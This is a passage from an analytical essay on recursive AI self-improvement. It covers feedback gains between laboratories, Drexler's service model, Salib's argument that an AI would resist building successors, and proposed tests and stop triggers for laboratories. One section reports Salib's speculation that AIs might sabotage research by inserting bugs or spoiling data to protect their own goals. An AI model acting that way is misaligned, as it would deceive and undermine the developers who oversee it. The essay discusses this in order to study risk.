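| Environment | Research effort | Delay before an improvement helps | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, little sharing | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open sharing, each laboratory below 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
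| Global competition, uneven sharing | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open environment has the least research effort but the shortest time from AGI to superintelligence, because the laboratories build on each other's work. A search confined to single laboratories could therefore find that every gain is below 1 and still miss a runaway. Burtsev chose the strength of the sharing, so the result doesn't show that openness speeds up real AI research more than secrecy does.

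The loop might also run between programs that cannot improve themselves. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to consist of many services that each do particular tasks, including developing new services. AI technology could then improve recursively without any single agent rewriting itself. He also argues that people could guide and monitor such research from outside its central loop without slowing it down much.

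For instance, one service might design faster chips, a second might use the chips to train better programming models, and a third might use those models to improve the chip-design software. None improves itself directly, so each has an internal gain of zero. But if every 10 percent improvement in one service leads to an 11 percent improvement in the next, then a 10 percent improvement in chip design leads to a further 13.3 percent improvement in chip design after one trip around the loop.

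The method can deal with this by treating the group of laboratories or services as the system, but the transfers between them are hard to measure. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's models sped up because of a training method that OpenAI had introduced a year earlier, a very important improvement took about a year to spread. Laboratories also hide what they learn from competitors, which makes the transfers smaller and harder to measure. In the example above, the combined gain would fall below 1 if each transfer fell from 0.4 to below 0.3.

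### Danger without a runaway

Kruel asked when Watson would become dangerous, but he could not have worked that out from the feedback gain alone, even if he had measured it perfectly. Suppose a program finds 10 security flaws a week in a company's software, and the engineers can repair 15. If someone improves the program by 30 percent and the feedback gain is 0.5, the total improvement eventually levels off at 60 percent. The program then finds 16 flaws a week, so unrepaired flaws pile up, and anyone who stole the program could exploit them.

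A large jump may not need any feedback, so *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats sudden jumps and self-improvement as separate questions. If computers are already plentiful when somebody builds the first human-level AI, its owners could immediately run many copies of it or run it much faster.

Self-improvement can also run away in an area that hardly matters. An AI might find better and better galactic algorithms, which are faster than others only on problems too large to arise in practice, and each might help it find the next one sooner. Its gain would be above 1, but nobody could use the results. The best reply is that the method was only meant to find the point where improvement feeds on itself. Researchers who want to know about danger also have to test for dangerous abilities after each addition, whatever the gain is.

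### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Most arguments for a runaway assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) disputes this assumption. Salib argues that a stronger AI threatens the AI that built it for the same reasons that it threatens people. It may have different goals, and it would be better at achieving them. Salib, a law professor, uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave.

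Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips. It earned rewards for bending metal into clips, so it came to value bending metal. If it trained a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is more efficient, and come to value casting. People who wanted paper clips would be pleased, but the original AI would think the metal was being used for the wrong purpose.

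Something similar happened in an experiment he cites, in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys when keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Exact copies might not be safe either, since an AI whose goal was to bend as much metal as possible *itself* would have to compete with its copies for metal.

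The outcome then depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and making sure that its successors share its goals. Salib thinks these run from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to make sure that an AI shares their goals. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time at about human level, "at least if the AIs have any say".

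That condition is the weakest point in his argument. In today's laboratories, people decide whether to train a successor. Salib admits that people might push AI past human level, either directly or with narrow tools that are not aware of their own goals, and he calls the use of such tools a "serious danger". Competition could also lead AIs to improve themselves against their individual interests, just as it leads companies to build AI that they consider risky. He suggests that AIs might cooperate better than people do, and might even sabotage research by adding bugs or spoiling data, but this is speculative.

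Many improvements would also leave an AI's goals unchanged. An optimizing compiler makes a program faster without changing what it does. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be a relatively safe improvement, though he thinks very high speed might change an AI's priorities. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training without needing to understand its own goals, so an AI may not need to recognise the risk before it can improve AI.

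So far, models in AI laboratories have done a great deal of work on their successors. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because he was writing about systems that could improve themselves without human help.

If he is right, a step-by-step search could mislead researchers, because a low gain might mean that the AI was unwilling to improve itself rather than unable to. Once it found a way to pass on its goals, the gain could jump without any new research ability. Researchers could test for this by giving an AI the same training code twice, describing it once as code for an unrelated model and once as code for its own successor. If the AI consistently found fewer improvements in the second case, reluctance would be the likely reason.

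### A more careful search

Researchers would have to test combinations of abilities to catch those that work only together. Ten abilities form 1,023 combinations, too many to try. A cheaper plan is to build a small system with all ten and then remove one at a time, which takes eleven runs. If two abilities depend on each other, removing either one will reveal the dependence. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $22,000 a run, the eleven runs would cost about $240,000.

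Removing abilities one at a time would miss the importance of any two that can replace each other, because the system could still use the other one. Removing every pair would take another 45 runs and cost about $1 million. A large laboratory could afford that, but a combination that has little effect in a small system might matter much more in a large one.

The search should also cover the whole research system, including people, computers, evaluators and other laboratories. To estimate how much one laboratory's improvements help another, a company could share some improvements with a partner immediately and others six months later, choosing at random which to delay. It could then compare the partner's progress with the immediate and delayed improvements. Companies may not want to reveal such results, but an outside group with access to several laboratories could combine their data without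 publishing the companies' methods.

Finally, researchers should track how the gain changes from one generation of models to the next, and estimate the contribution of the fastest loops separately. They should also decide in advance when to stop. Fermi's pile had an automatic control rod to stop the reaction at a preset level. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the rod slammed into the pile on the morning of the experiment because someone had set its trigger too low, which delayed the team by a few hours.

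A laboratory could set its own trigger with a similar margin. Suppose it estimates the gain at 0.75, give or take 0.15, and the gain has been rising by about 0.12 with each generation. The next generation would probably have a gain of 0.87, but it could be as high as 1.02, so a cautious laboratory would stop before training it. The laboratory should also avoid multiplying its computing power tenfold between two measurements, since a trend measured in small steps is a poor guide to the effect of a large one.
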